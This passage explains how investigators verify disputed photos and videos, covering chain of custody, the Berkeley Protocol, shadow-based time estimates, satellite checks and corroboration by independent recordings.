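Investigators usually start by looking for the original file, which has more detail than a copy from social media and may still have its metadata. The phone that made it may also hold other pictures from seconds before and after. When investigators receive the file, they compute its hash and start a log of everyone who handles it, known as a chain of custody. A matching hash at trial shows that nobody has changed the file since they received it, though not that it was genuine to begin with.

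The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the same approach for material from the internet. Investigators who follow it record where and when they collected an item and preserve a copy with its hash, in case the original post disappears. They then examine the source, the technical properties of the file and what it shows.

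To establish the place, an investigator compares buildings, signs and the skyline with maps, street photographs and satellite images. Shadows can help with the time. Suppose a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 2.4 metres long on flat ground. The Sun's height above the horizon, a, is then given by

tan a = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75, so a ≈ 37°

On the day of an equinox, a simple formula connects that height with the time:

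sin a = cos(latitude) × cos H

H is how far the Sun has moved from its midday position, at 15° an hour. In Cairo (latitude 30°), H comes to about 46°, so someone took the picture roughly three hours before or after solar noon. The direction of the shadow shows which. Measuring the shadow 10% too short shifts the answer by about 15 minutes, so the method can distinguish morning from midday but can't settle a dispute over five minutes. A careful forger could also calculate the right shadow, so a match is only modest evidence that a picture is genuine. A clear mismatch is a good reason to doubt the claimed time or place.

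Satellite images can confirm where a scene is and whether a building was still standing the day before. But Abu-Fadel reports that Planet Labs, which operates imaging satellites, stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Google later added a feature to Google Earth that could generate fake satellite views, then withdrew it after criticism. Investigators now also need to check where their reference images came from.

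Detectors and weak provenance signals can help specialists, who can weigh them against the other evidence. Young and colleagues cite WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force as an example of people who can use such signals safely. The Force puts journalists and fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts. Van Ess also favours combining methods and expects anyone who relies only on a detector or only on traditional detective work to fail.

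### Why independent footage is so valuable

The best evidence for a disputed recording is usually another recording by someone who had no connection with the first person, like the second photographer's pictures from Niloofar Square. Suppose three people film the same event, and each recording is ten times as likely to exist if the event happened as if somebody invented it. Starting from even odds, the three together give

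10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1

that the event happened. If somebody plants a forged AI watermark on one of the recordings, an investigator can throw that recording out entirely and still have odds of 100 to 1. Conversely, someone who wants people to believe in an invented event has to produce three consistent fakes and get them to the public through three people who appear unconnected. The method therefore resists false attribution in both directions, and it doesn't depend on any company's checker.

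The multiplication is valid only if the recordings are independent. Three videos from one anonymous account, even from different angles, may be little stronger as evidence than one. Young and colleagues expect AI systems to get better at altering a scene consistently across several camera views, and people to combine real and invented events into convincing false histories. Different camera angles alone will therefore prove less, and investigators will increasingly have to establish that the recordings were made by separate people.

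Corroboration can also be impossible. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that far less open-source footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine, so investigators have fewer chances to compare recordings. Someone who films abuse in a private home or a prison cell will probably be the only person filming, so a signed original and a careful chain of custody may be the only technical evidence that the recording is genuine.

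Proving that footage is genuine may also not settle what happened. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza in October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its analysis when new videos appeared, but its overall assessment didn't change.

All of this takes time, which favours the person making the accusation. The New York Times needed two days to answer ERFI's thread about the Tehran crowd, even with the photographer's name and the original picture. The work is also becoming more expensive. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, said that investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need costly software. A large newsroom can examine only a tiny fraction of its agency pictures this closely, so a signature that a computer can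 check in a moment is useful even when it can't settle a serious dispute.
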